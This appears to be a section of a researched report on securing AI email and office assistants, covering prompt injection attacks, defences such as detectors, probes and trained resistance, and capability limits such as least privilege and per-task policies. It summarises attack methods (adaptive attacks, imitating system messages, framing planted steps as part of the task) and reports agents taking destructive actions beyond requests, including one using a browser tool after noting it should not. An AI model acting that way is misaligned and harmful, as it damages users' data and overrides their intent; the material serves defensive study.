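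Retrying helps little on tasks that a model consistently gets wrong. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of analytical work, 11 of 13 agents never got all three attempts right on one type of task.

Other benchmarks use office tools directly. *Claw-Eval* (2026) has 300 tasks and scores agents on what they did, not on what they reported doing. Its leaderboard uses pass^3, according to *Reward Engine* (2026). Some of its tasks involve reading mail, looking up contacts and scheduling meetings. *TTHE* (2026) tested a DeepSeek model, running inside OpenClaw, on 30 of these office tasks that it had found difficult. Revising the agent's instructions and skills, without changing the model, raised its average score from 48.9 to 69.4 percent. Both figures include partial credit, so they do not show how often the agent got a task entirely right.

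*ClawEnvKit* (2026), which generates similar tests, gives an example that resembles an assistant's everyday work. The agent has to find the week's meetings with outside attendees, look up their details and send each of them a reminder. A safety check confirms that it deletes no events while doing so.

### What stronger models have changed

Newer models take fewer drastic actions in some tests. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* summarises Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026. In a test of destructive actions on live systems, Mythos Preview failed 0.8 percent of the time, compared with 25.0 percent for the earlier Claude Opus 4.5.

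The improvement has not been steady. For its June 2026 system card, Anthropic took real coding sessions in which a Claude model had done something destructive without adequate permission, rewound them to just before that point and let other models continue. Mythos 5 did about as badly as Mythos Preview and worse than Claude Opus 4.8. It went beyond the request more often than either, and its destructive actions tended to have wider effects, for example on a shared database instead of local files. Still, Anthropic flagged only 1 to 2 percent of sessions for such behaviour. In the missing-email type of test, Mythos 5 was slightly more overeager than both models, but instructions discouraging this reduced the rate.

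Agents sometimes make these mistakes even when they have the information to avoid them. In one session, Mythos 5 was taking screenshots of a website with a tool that could take control of the user's browser. It noticed that the user was in a video meeting and wrote that it should not interfere, then used the tool anyway. Its saved notes already contained a safer method. The June results are no longer current. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 followed in September, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the November release.

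A more capable agent does not solve the problem of limits lost in compaction, because it cannot follow a rule that is missing from its record. In one of Chen's experiments, the model GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7 percent of runs when it worked from its own summaries, but in 53 percent when it worked from summaries by DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Newer models do not reliably keep users' limits in their summaries either. In tests by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.4 mini kept 98 percent of the limits under the best conditions and 6.7 percent under the worst.

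## Training the model and screening what it reads

Developers can use written rules, markers in the text or training to make the model less likely to obey planted instructions. They can also run a separate program that screens emails and other tool results for such instructions before the model acts on them. Both approaches leave the assistant with all its tools, which suits a general-purpose product, but an attacker who gets past these defences can use everything the assistant has access to.

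Test results depend heavily on how hard the testers try. Many developers use a fixed list of known attacks, whereas an adaptive attacker revises the attack to suit the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports adaptive attacks on 12 published defences, some meant to stop prompt injection and others to stop jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get round a model's rules. In many of the experiments, a program proposed messages, scored how well each one worked and revised the best over many rounds. More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in an online contest. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the rates in this study were above 90 percent for most of the 12.

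### Rules in the system prompt

The system prompt holds the developer's standing instructions, which users normally don't see. A developer can add a rule telling the model to treat emails as information and never follow instructions in them. If the rule works, the model carries out the user's request and ignores the planted one. But like the role labels, the rule is only more text in the record. Nasr and colleagues tested several defences, including a prompt optimised by a program to resist jailbreaks, and their attacks succeeded against that prompt 98 percent of the time.

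The wording of a system prompt can matter more than the choice of model. In *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, Litvak (2026) had 11 models act as email agents under 10 prompts and decide whether to follow the links in 2,000 synthetic emails, half of them phishing. GPT-4o mini let through under 1 percent of the phishing emails with a prompt that put security first, and 97 percent with one that stressed efficiency. The emails were written to fool people and contained no commands for an AI, so the study measures how well models judge suspicious mail, which is only part of what an assistant needs.

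Litvak also wrote prompts that told models which signs to look for, above all whether the domain in a link matched the sender's. In the best result, a model caught 93.7 percent of phishing and wrongly blocked 3.8 percent of legitimate mail. But an attacker can register one domain and use it for both the address and the link. Against such emails, the prompts' detection rates fell by up to half. Litvak examined longer answers from models that had let these emails through, and 98 percent of the answers treated the match as a sign of legitimacy, as the prompts had told the models to do.

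The rule would also work less well in an office than it did in the test. The domains matched in 98.4 percent of Litvak's legitimate emails, but real colleagues often send links to shared documents and video calls hosted elsewhere. On a separate set of emails with such links, false alarms rose sharply. Some capable models did up to 19 percentage points worse with a narrow rule than with general advice to be careful, apparently because they stopped considering other signs. One instruction raised one model's false-alarm rate by 2.6 points and another's by 65, so developers have to test the prompt again when they change models. Litvak recommends giving the agent facts that a sender cannot easily fake, such as the age of a domain.

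### Marking outside text

Developers can also change how the untrusted text appears in the record. Spotlighting, a technique from 2024, uses special markers to help the model distinguish the user's words from outside material. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside material, so the model reads it last. Both techniques add text around the email in the hope that the model will stick to the user's task.

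On AgentDojo, a test suite of simulated tasks that include email, the suite's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time against spotlighting and sandwiching. The adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues succeeded more than 95 percent of the time, and human contestants found 265 ways past spotlighting and 178 past sandwiching. A common attack presented the harmful action as a step that the user's task required. Reminding the model of the task doesn't help then, because the planted step appears to serve it.

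### Training on attacks and on priorities

Developers train the model on records that contain planted instructions until it tends to do what the user asked and ignore those instructions. Many also teach it to follow the developer's standing instructions over the user's requests when the two conflict, and not to treat text in tool results as instructions.

Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, obeyed only 2 percent of the fixed attacks in AgentDojo. Nasr and colleagues raised that to 96 percent with their own attacks, which also succeeded against StruQ, another defence of this kind, in every case they tried. Most of their successful attacks on these trained models imitated system-level messages. Ranking instructions by source helps little if the model misjudges who wrote the text, which is the role confusion that Ye and colleagues measured. It also helps little when the planted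 text doesn't conflict with anyone's instructions. For example, an email that describes a supposed company procedure for rescheduling meetings may look like useful information about how to do what the user asked.

Nasr and colleagues draw a lesson from earlier work on image recognition, where training on existing attacks quickly failed against new ones. Generating new attacks against the model throughout its training helped, but protected only against the kinds of attack used.

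Training nevertheless seems to make a large difference. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan, in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models in simulated tasks. In one task, the agent was checking for urgent mail, and the attacker tried to make it mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Across the competition, success rates ranged from 0.5 percent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. General ability explained little of this variation. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a hard science test, but attackers succeeded nearly twice as often against Gemini. The team attributes most of the variation to how each company trains its models.

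Most of those attacks counted as successful only if the agent's final answer did not reveal what had happened. Counting every harmful action, revealed or not, gives higher rates of about 16 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1 to 3 percent for the most robust models. These rates are more relevant to a mailbox, because forwarding a confidential file does harm even if the assistant then admits it.

Newer models are usually harder to attack, though not always. When Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 attacks that had worked on at least one model, 45 percent succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 percent against its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. But Anthropic found Claude Opus 4.8 somewhat less robust to prompt injection than Opus 4.7, and relied on its other safeguards to compensate.

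### Detectors

A detector is a separate program, often a small language model, that scores how much a piece of text resembles an attack. If the score is above a threshold, the software blocks the text or warns the user. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more ordinary mail.

Attacks are rare, so even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that one email in 10,000 is hostile, and that a detector catches 95 percent of attacks and wrongly flags 1 percent of everything else. For every attack it catches, it will flag about 100 harmless emails. If the software asks the user about each flagged email, the user will probably learn to dismiss the warnings without reading them.

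Nasr and colleagues got past three of four detectors more than 90 percent of the time, and past the fourth 71 percent of the time. Their program had access to the detector's score after each attempt, which a real attacker usually wouldn't have. But many of the successful messages contained no obvious attempt to override the user, and a detector could not have flagged them without also flagging many more harmless messages. The team still considers detectors worth having because they are easy to add and stop unsophisticated attacks.

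Another method, MELON, looks for the effects of an attack. It runs the agent a second time on the same tool results, with the user's request replaced by a harmless request for a summary. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the outside text probably caused it. An attacker can defeat this with a message that takes effect only in the real run. Nasr and colleagues' attack program succeeded 76 percent of the time without information about how MELON worked, and 95 percent with it.

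Another problem for email detectors is that attacks change. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (Hashmi, Patel and Yin, 2026) used about 460,000 submissions to a public challenge in which contestants attacked an email assistant. For an attack to succeed, the assistant had to retrieve the email, the defences had to miss it, and the assistant had to call the sending tool with the right recipient and content. Only 0.72 percent of submissions succeeded.

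The researchers scored their detectors with F1, which combines the share of attacks caught (recall, R) with the share of alarms that are real (precision, P) as 2PR/(P + R). A perfect detector scores 1. A detector that predicted whether an email would trigger a tool call scored 0.527 when the researchers mixed all the submissions and set some aside for testing. It scored 0.077 when they trained it on the challenge's first phase and tested it on the second. The second score is a better guide to how a detector will perform in use, where it always faces attacks written after its training.

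Checking the details of a tool call looked more promising. A model that predicted whether the recipient was the one the attacker wanted had an F1 score of 0.939 on the later phase. This probably overstates how well it predicts, because a high F1 is easy to get when most cases are positive. On another measure, where guessing scores 0.5, the model scored only 0.625.

Hashmi and colleagues built a detector that combines a reading of the text, predictions for each stage, and a check for actions that the email requests but the user did not. When set strictly to limit false alarms, it averaged an F1 of 0.406 across five test datasets, compared with 0.216 for the best of five ready-made detectors. It is still too weak to be an assistant's main protection. If precision and recall were equal, a score of 0.406 would mean that it missed about six attacks in ten and that about six in ten of its alarms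 were false.

Training on harmless examples that resemble attacks produced a clearer gain. One version of the detector wrongly flagged 65.2 percent of a set of harmless texts containing words such as "ignore" or "cancel", which are common in mail about meetings. After the team added such examples to the training data, the detector flagged 0.6 percent. Its score on one set of real attacks fell slightly, from 0.770 to 0.730. But the added examples came from the same collection of 339 texts as the test, so the improvement may be smaller on an actual inbox.

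### The Gray Swan benchmark

Gray Swan also turns attacks from its competitions into a benchmark. Anthropic published results from one version of it in the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1. That version has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which Gray Swan chose because they tended to work on several models. Anthropic reports the attack success rate at k, the share of test cases in which at least one of k attempts works. The table compares the measured rates with predictions from a simple formula based on the rate for one attempt.

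| Model | k = 1 | k = 10 | Formula | k = 15 | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 3.9% | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 5.8% | 6.5% | 8.6% |

The best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2 percent at k = 15, and most others were between 24 and 53 percent. The Claude models ran without Anthropic's special safeguards against injection.

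At k = 15, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 0.0 percent of cases when it used tools, 0.3 percent when it wrote code, and 4.1 percent when it controlled a screen by looking at images and clicking. This suggests that an assistant using Fable 5.1 is safer reading mail through a tool than operating a mail website. The same may not hold for other models. Across the 13 models in the earlier competition, tool use was the most vulnerable setting, with 4.82 percent of attack attempts succeeding, compared with 3.13 percent for screen control.

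These results are for a fixed list of attacks, and none of the models had been a target in the competitions that produced the list. Such scores can also go out of date. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Opus 5's rate at k = 15 was 2.0 percent when Anthropic released the model. By September the rate was 4.8 percent. Anthropic had changed how it ran the test, but had also added nine scenarios and 670 attacks.

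### Why repeated attempts do less than the formula predicts

If attempts are independent and each works with probability p, at least one of k attempts works with probability 1-(1-p)^k. The measured rates in the table are lower than this formula predicts. Rounding could explain the difference for Fable 5.1, since a true rate of 0.07 percent would appear as 0.1 percent and give 1.0 percent at k = 15. Rounding cannot explain the whole gap at k = 15 for the other two models.

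The gap grows much larger with more attempts. The Decoder reported Gray Swan results for the older Opus 4.5 of 4.7 percent for one attempt, 33.6 percent for ten and 63 percent for 100, whereas the formula gives 38 percent for ten and 99 percent for 100.

As with Li and colleagues' business tasks, some scenarios are much easier to break than others, which the average doesn't show. Suppose every scenario has a 1 percent chance of breaking on each attempt. After 100 attempts at each, an attacker will have broken about 63 percent of them. Now suppose one scenario in ten has a 10 percent chance and the rest always hold. The average for a single attempt is still 1 percent, but no number of attempts will break more than a tenth of the scenarios.

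The competition results fit this explanation. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5 and succeeded in 13 of 37 scenarios. At the average success rate of 0.5 percent, with attempts spread evenly, the formula gives about 30 scenarios. Participants chose where to spend their effort, which may account for part of the difference. Attempts are also not independent, since a person who tries ten versions of one idea may fail ten times for the same reason.

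An average can therefore overstate the risk for someone whose assistant handles only requests that resist attacks well, and understate it for someone who regularly makes a vulnerable kind of request. The formula can also underestimate the risk from an attacker who learns from each failure.

### Probes and a trained attacker

In research, a probe usually reads a model's internal activity, as Ye and colleagues' classifier did. Anthropic uses "probe" for a safeguard that checks each tool result before the model acts on it and flags text that looks like a planted instruction.

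Anthropic tested it with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan. Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it on newer ones in the same scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. It later trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. The models in the table all reasoned before answering.

| Model | Attacker | Attempts that worked, without probes | With probes | Scenarios broken, without probes | With probes |
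|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | Original | 9.26% | 2.05% | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | Original | 2.68% | 0.39% | 27 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | Original | 0.3% | 0.09% | 7 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| Fable 5.1 | Stronger | 56.87% | 12.80% | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | Stronger | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | Stronger | 19.47% | 15.76% | 36 of 40 | 35 of 40 |

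The figures for Fable 5.1 mostly describe Opus 4.8, an older model. When one of Anthropic's classifiers flags a request as possibly useful for hacking, the software passes it to Opus 4.8, which answered 95 percent of the requests that got a valid response in the original test. None of the attacks worked on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself in that test, or on the 2,826 it answered in the stronger test. Those requests were not a random sample, because the classifier had already removed the ones that looked most like hacking.

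The whole product matters to a user, including the older model behind it. In this case, a safeguard against misuse made the product easier to attack through planted text. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

With either attacker, the probes stopped nearly four-fifths of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded against Fable 5.1. For Sonnet 5, they stopped only about a fifth of such attacks from the stronger attacker. A likely reason is that attacks good enough to get past Sonnet 5 were also good enough to get past the probes.

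Probes also made little difference when the model controlled a screen. Two of 2,800 attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded, with or without probes. VentureBeat reported that when Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, controlled a screen, attackers succeeded within 200 attempts 78.6 percent of the time without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them.

Results were better in a web browser, where Anthropic combined the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. Attacks on Fable 5.1 worked in 10 of 110 scenarios without these safeguards and in none with them. Anthropic had developed those attacks against Opus 4.7 and did not adapt them to the newer model or its safeguards.

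Anthropic has since released stronger models, including Opus 5.5 later in September and Fable 5.2 in November. It reports that Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in its system card.

### Whether a low success rate is enough

Critics argue that security should not depend on attacks being unlikely to work, because an attacker needs only one success. In August 2025 the security specialist Bruce Schneier wrote, "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Models have become much harder to attack since then, but the argument applies even when attacks rarely succeed. If an email worked on one assistant in 1,000, independently each time, an attacker who sent it to 1,000 people would have a 63 percent chance of at least one success. Dziemian and colleagues likewise consider low success rates a real risk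 when agents may process thousands of outside messages a day.

Developers reply that tests exaggerate what attackers can do. Participants in the competition could see the whole conversation up to the planted text and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Gray Swan trained Shade on the same scenarios it used for the test, and allowed many attempts at each. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they are attacking and don't get as many attempts, because repeated attempts make detection more likely. Anthropic also layers its defences, using probes to examine what comes in and an action classifier to examine what the model tries to do, so an attack has to get past both. OpenAI also continues to add defences, although according to The Decoder it said in December 2025 that the problem might never be fully solved.

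The argument about repeated attempts is stronger for attacks on one person's mailbox than for a mass mailing, in which each recipient gets a single email. But a mass mailing gives the provider many copies to find and block.

A second layer of defense helps less when it fails on the same messages as the first. Suppose a model obeys 1 percent of attacks and a detector misses 20 percent. If the failures are unrelated, 0.2 percent of attacks get past both. If the detector misses every attack that fools the model, the rate stays at 1 percent. The Shade results include examples close to both cases, so a developer has to test the layers together rather than multiply their separate rates.

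The two sides also consider different losses. A provider can reasonably count a fall in the attack success rate from 5 percent to 1 percent as a large reduction in harm across all its users. But a company whose unannounced merger is in one executive's mailbox may find 1 percent unacceptable, especially if the attacker can keep trying. Deciding whether a rate is acceptable also requires knowing what the assistant can do once an attack works.

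Some of the strongest evidence against relying on the model comes from the competition paper, which researchers from the model developers OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta helped write. It concluded that training needs support from designs that limit what an agent can do and keep untrusted text from determining its actions.

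## Limiting what the assistant can do

An attacker who completely fools the model still cannot make it send an email if the software gives it no tool for sending. Such limits work even if nobody recognises the attack, and many also limit the damage from the model's own mistakes. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend five general practices that every agent should follow as far as possible.

- **Action sandboxing.** Give each action only the permissions, tools and network access it needs.
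- **Strict data formatting.** Make the model read or write data in a fixed form instead of free text.
- **User permissions.** Check who the user is, and never let the agent access more than that person can.
- **User confirmation.** Ask the user before sensitive actions.
- **Data and action attribution.** Show the user which data and reasoning led to a result.

Confirmation and attribution only work if the user pays attention. Sandboxes, formats and permissions keep working when nobody is watching.

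### Sandboxes, formats and permissions

A sandbox is a closed environment in which a program can use only what its developer has put there. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also suggest replacing general tools with narrow ones. Their example is `find`, a standard command that searches for files but can also run code on them. An agent that only needs to search should get a version that only searches. In a mailbox, the equivalent might be a tool that can only move a message to one of the user's existing folders.

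Strict formats limit what can pass from one part of the system to another. Software can enforce a format as the model writes, by blocking any token that would break it, or check the finished output and make the model try again if it breaks the format. In one of the paper's case studies, a coding agent gets a formal list of functions instead of seeing outside documentation directly. The function names can be at most 30 characters long, which leaves little room for a planted instruction.

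An assistant could treat a meeting request the same way, reducing the email to a date, a start time and a length before the model that controls the calendar sees it. An attacker could still get a meeting moved by supplying a false date, because the format does not ensure that the values are true. Formats also suit some jobs much better than others. A project's status does not fit into three fields, and adding a free-text field for "notes" would let instructions through again.

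Capping a personal assistant's permissions at the user's own helps little, since the user can already read and delete the whole mailbox. The developer also has to fit the permissions to the task. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives the example of an agent that processes invoices and notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse. The vendor and the amount may both be within its limits, but renewing would commit the company to a contract that nobody asked the agent to make. OpenAI recommends credentials that cover one task and expire soon afterwards. Gmail's permission scopes are much broader, so the developer has to add the narrower limits.

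### Least privilege for mail and calendars

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its task needs. For mail, this means granting permission to read, draft, send and delete separately. *Prompt injection, where each Proton Bridge MCP defence stops* (2026), from the small software company Considus, describes one way to do this in a product that connects assistants to Proton Mail. The user chooses one of three modes. `readonly` provides no tool that can change mail or files, `organise` adds filing, labelling and drafting, and `full` adds the five tools that send mail. In `organise` mode the assistant has no sending tool, so an attacker gains nothing by persuading the model to send mail.

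Calendar permissions need similar distinctions. An assistant that can only add private events is much less dangerous than one that can invite guests, because an invitation is also a message and its description can contain private information.

Code can also restrict who receives mail. Considus' software records where each address first appeared. The assistant can write to addresses from the sender, recipient, copy and reply fields of messages, but not to an address that has appeared only in the text of a message or an attachment. Only the user can add exceptions, in a settings file that the assistant cannot access. This rule would probably have stopped the forwarding in the October invoice campaign, unless the accounts-payable address had already appeared in one of those fields. It doesn't stop the assistant from replying to a hostile sender, because that address is in the sender field.

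OpenAI recommends giving an agent an identity separate from its user's. An assistant with its own account could have access to one shared calendar or folder instead of everything, and an administrator could cut it off without locking out the user. Its messages would also come from its own address, so a colleague might hesitate before approving a payment it requested, though some colleagues would trust the assistant as much as its user.

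The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre recommends capping tool calls, retries and spending. A cap of 20 deletions an hour would have saved most of the 200 or more emails that Summer Yue's assistant deleted. Caps do little to prevent data theft, because a single email can contain the whole secret.

Removing web access closes the route that EchoLeak used. *Agentic Email* describes a person whose agent has no internet access and saves proposed replies in a text file. The replies are in plain text because formatted text can hide instructions. The article accepts that these restrictions make the agent far less capable. It also warns that many services reset passwords by email, so an attacker who controls a mail assistant might be able to take over the user's other accounts. A developer could prevent the assistant from seeing password-reset emails.

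| Limit | What it blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | Sending as the user; hiding or deleting messages | Leaks through web requests; false summaries |
| Drafting without sending | Messages the user never sees | A false or data-carrying draft that the user sends |
| Approved recipients only | Leaks by email to anyone else | False messages to approved colleagues |
| A cap on volume | Mass mailing and mass deletion | One leaked file or one false message |
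| Archiving without deletion | Permanent loss | Hiding a message where the user rarely looks |
| No web access | Leaks through links and images | Leaks by email; false summaries |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn against treating mail within the organisation as safe, since blocking outside recipients does nothing about false messages to colleagues.

### Sources, sinks and Safe Url

OpenAI uses source and sink analysis, a method from conventional security, to find the dangerous combinations. A source is a way for an outsider to influence the assistant, and a sink is an action that becomes dangerous under that influence. In EchoLeak, the source was an incoming email and the sink was the automatic loading of an image. The developer looks for every path from a source to a sink and tries to block it. An email assistant has to read incoming mail, its main source, so most of the restrictions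 have to go on the sinks.

OpenAI compares the assistant to a customer-service worker who can give refunds and gift cards. Some customers will falsely claim that a refund never arrived, or threaten the worker. The company gives the worker rules but expects some customers to get past them, so its software caps what any one customer can receive. OpenAI recommends building the controls that a company would place on a person in the assistant's position. The comparison works best when the harm can be capped. A company can decide how much money it is willing to lose to a dishonest customer, but a single leaked email can reveal an unannounced merger.

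Safe Url, the check that ChatGPT uses to stop conversations leaking to third parties, limits one sink, the web request. A web address can contain data, which whoever runs the site can read in the server's records. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) gives two reasons why a list of trusted sites is not a sufficient defence. Many trusted sites redirect visitors elsewhere, much as an approved Microsoft service passed on the data in EchoLeak. A strict list also produces so many warnings about harmless sites that users learn to click through them.

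OpenAI therefore checks the exact address instead of the site.

1. A crawler, a program that explores the public web, builds an index of addresses. It has no access to users' conversations or accounts.
2. When ChatGPT is about to load an address automatically, software looks for that address in the index.
3. If the address is there, ChatGPT loads it. If not, the software tells ChatGPT to try another site, or warns the user that the address may contain information from the conversation.

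A web address that was already public is unlikely to contain one user's secrets. But users also get extra warnings about harmless pages that the crawler hasn't seen. If a site's owner has asked OpenAI not to catalogue it, OpenAI asks the user to confirm every link to it.

OpenAI says the check covers only data leaked through the address itself, and that a page may still contain false or hostile text. According to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, by a researcher who reported the original flaw in 2023, OpenAI's first version had gaps and was missing from some of its apps. He calls the newer version a significant improvement, but says that small amounts of information can still leak and that OpenAI's developers have to remember to use it everywhere.

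### Which powers to combine

A simpler rule for users and developers, from *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025), is not to combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally in one agent. An attacker can steal data from an agent with that combination. *Agentic Email* points out that direct access to an email account provides all three.

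Willison was particularly worried about people who assemble their own assistants from separate tools. Companies had fixed almost all the attacks he had collected, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave, but no company controls which tools a user combines. A tool that reads mail may be acceptable until the user adds another that opens web pages.

The trifecta covers only theft. An assistant that deletes mail on a stranger's orders does not need to communicate with anyone. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers such cases too. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta says, an agent should have at most two of these properties in a session:

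- **A.** It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B.** It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C.** It can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not act on its own. A person has to approve its actions, or the developer has to supply some other reliable check.

Meta describes each option for a hypothetical email assistant. Without A, the assistant reads mail only from trustworthy senders, such as close friends. This protection depends on reliably checking who sent a message, and one of the October phishing emails appeared to come from the recipient's own address. Without B, the assistant has no access to sensitive data, which rules out most of an executive assistant's work. Without C, it sends mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. This version can still send mail, so "at most two" means two in full and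 the third under restrictions.

An agent can also change its combination of capabilities during a session. For example, it might research a question on the web without access to private data, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

Meta's original diagram marked every pair of properties as "safe". Willison (2025) objected in *New prompt injection papers* that an agent with A and C can do harm even without private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B includes any system that matters to the user's security, so an agent without B can change only unimportant things, such as files in a sandbox. Meta changed the label to "lower risk". Under Ayzenberg's definition, whether an agent has B depends on what the developer counts as sensitive. If a calendar counts, an assistant that reads strangers' invitations and answers them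 has all three properties even if it never opens the mailbox. Willison still thought the rule was the best practical advice available.

A poisoned memory can bypass a rule that applies to each session separately, because it can influence a later session that contains no outside mail. To prevent this, the developer has to treat memories drawn from outside text as untrusted input.

Meta says the rule does not cover an agent's own mistakes or false information in its answers, and that a user may approve a harmful action without reviewing it. Meta also expects the rule to be hard to apply to agents that work in the background, where asking for approval is disruptive or ineffective. Assistants that start work whenever a message arrives are background agents of this kind.

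### Progent: a policy for each task

The Rule of Two sets limits for a whole session, but one task may need very different access from the next. Progent, the defence in Fei and colleagues' compaction tests, gives each task its own policy. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) defines a policy as a list of rules that allow or forbid calls to a tool if its inputs meet certain conditions. For the schedule request, a policy might allow `calendar.read` only for today and `email.write` only to the boss's address.

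Ordinary software checks every tool call against the policy before running it. Rules that forbid a call override rules that allow it, and the software blocks any call that no rule covers. When it blocks a call, it gives the agent the reason so that the agent can continue with the user's task. No model takes part in this check, so a persuasive email cannot influence it.

A language model writes the first policy from the user's request, before any outside text arrives. For some tasks, it becomes clear only later what is needed. In the paper's main example, the user asks the agent to carry out the actions listed in an email from Alice.

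1. The first policy allows only a search for Alice's email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent mail, posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The model proposes adding the tools for this. Because the change widens the policy, it needs approval.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the model narrows the posting rule to that name. Progent applies this change automatically.
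4. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. If the instruction fools the model that updates the policy, the model will propose adding the email tool. That also widens the policy, so the tool stays blocked unless someone approves it.

Let A(P) be the set of calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ is a narrowing if A(P′) ⊆ A(P), and an expansion if it allows even one call that P did not. Because the rules are logical formulas, a program called an SMT solver can tell a narrowing from an expansion without testing every possible call. Between approvals, the set of allowed calls can only stay the same or shrink, a property Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement.

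They tested Progent with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the suite of simulated tasks that Nasr and colleagues also used.

| Setting | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| First policy only, never updated | 2.5% |
| Updates, with every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
| A person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

The agent completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. A cruder defence, which removes whole tools that the task does not seem to need, let more attacks through and left the agent completing fewer legitimate tasks, because it cannot allow email to one person and block it to another. On a second benchmark, ASB, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 70.3 to 3.9 percent. Most of the remaining failures involved harmful tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

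The 1.0 percent figure provides little evidence about the guarantee. Every expansion was approved automatically, so the solver's check stopped nothing and the result depended on the model that wrote the policies. Refusing every expansion lowered the rate further, but would prevent a task like Alice's list. Approving expansions need not be a great burden, since they made up only 6 percent of updates on AgentDojo. The burden could be heavier for someone who delegates a whole inbox, which benchmarks largely overlook.

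*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent for covering only tool calls, for depending on correct policies, and for an update process that hostile text might use to loosen the limits. The solver prevents this loosening only if whoever approves expansions refuses the bad ones. Shi and colleagues accept that Progent cannot stop an attack that stays within the permissions a task needs. For example, a rule that allows an email to the boss does not check whether the email is true. The guarantee also assumes that the user's request is genuine. This assumption failed in Fei and colleagues' experiments, where Progent treated a model-written summary as the user's request.

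Progent still compares well with newer systems. In *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection*, Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues (2026) judged 11 earlier defences on six criteria. Progent met five, failing only the requirement that developers can add it without modifying the agent. Shi and colleagues offer a version that meets this requirement, but it cannot check tools built into the agent.

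Kashyap and colleagues' own system, Argus, works in the core of the operating system and blocked an average of 74.1 percent of attacks in tests on agents that run commands on a computer. It may suit an email assistant less well, because an email to the boss and one to an attacker can both look to the operating system like a connection to the same mail service.

### Undo and logs

Any policy loose enough to be useful will allow some wrong actions, so it matters whether the user can reverse them. OpenAI advises organisations to identify the most consequential action an agent can complete before someone or something else makes an independent decision. Saving a draft affects no one outside the mailbox. If the assistant archives a message instead of deleting it, the user can put it back.

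Software can also delay outgoing mail so the user can cancel it. The delay has to suit the user's habits. Ten minutes may be enough during office hours, but mail that the assistant writes overnight would have to wait until morning.

An undo feature helps much more with mistakes and deletions than with leaks, because once an outsider has read a confidential file, nobody can reverse that. OpenAI notes that after the assistant has read sensitive data, requiring approval before it sends a message does not undo that access or stop the data from leaving by another permitted route. Limits on what the assistant can read therefore matter even when every outgoing message needs approval.

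Users need to know what happened before they can repair damage. OpenAI's minimum for a log includes who started the task, which agent acted, what it did and to what destination, which approvals applied, and what changed as a result. Undoing a change also requires a record of the earlier state. If the log lists each message with its old and new folders, instead of just "tidied inbox", software can move every message back. The user could also use the list to find a message that an attacker had tried to hide.

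The software that runs the tool calls should write the log, because a model's output sometimes describes work it has not done. That software should keep the log where the assistant cannot edit it. Logging a full copy of every email would create a second store of private data to protect, so OpenAI recommends keeping references and details of decisions instead of the content where possible.

Before repairing anything, the user has to stop the assistant, which Yue could not do from her phone. OpenAI points out that ending a task may leave a credential that still works elsewhere, and that revoking the credential does not stop work already under way. A stop button for an executive assistant should therefore end the task and revoke the credential, and the user should be able to reach it from any device.

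## Asking the user to confirm actions

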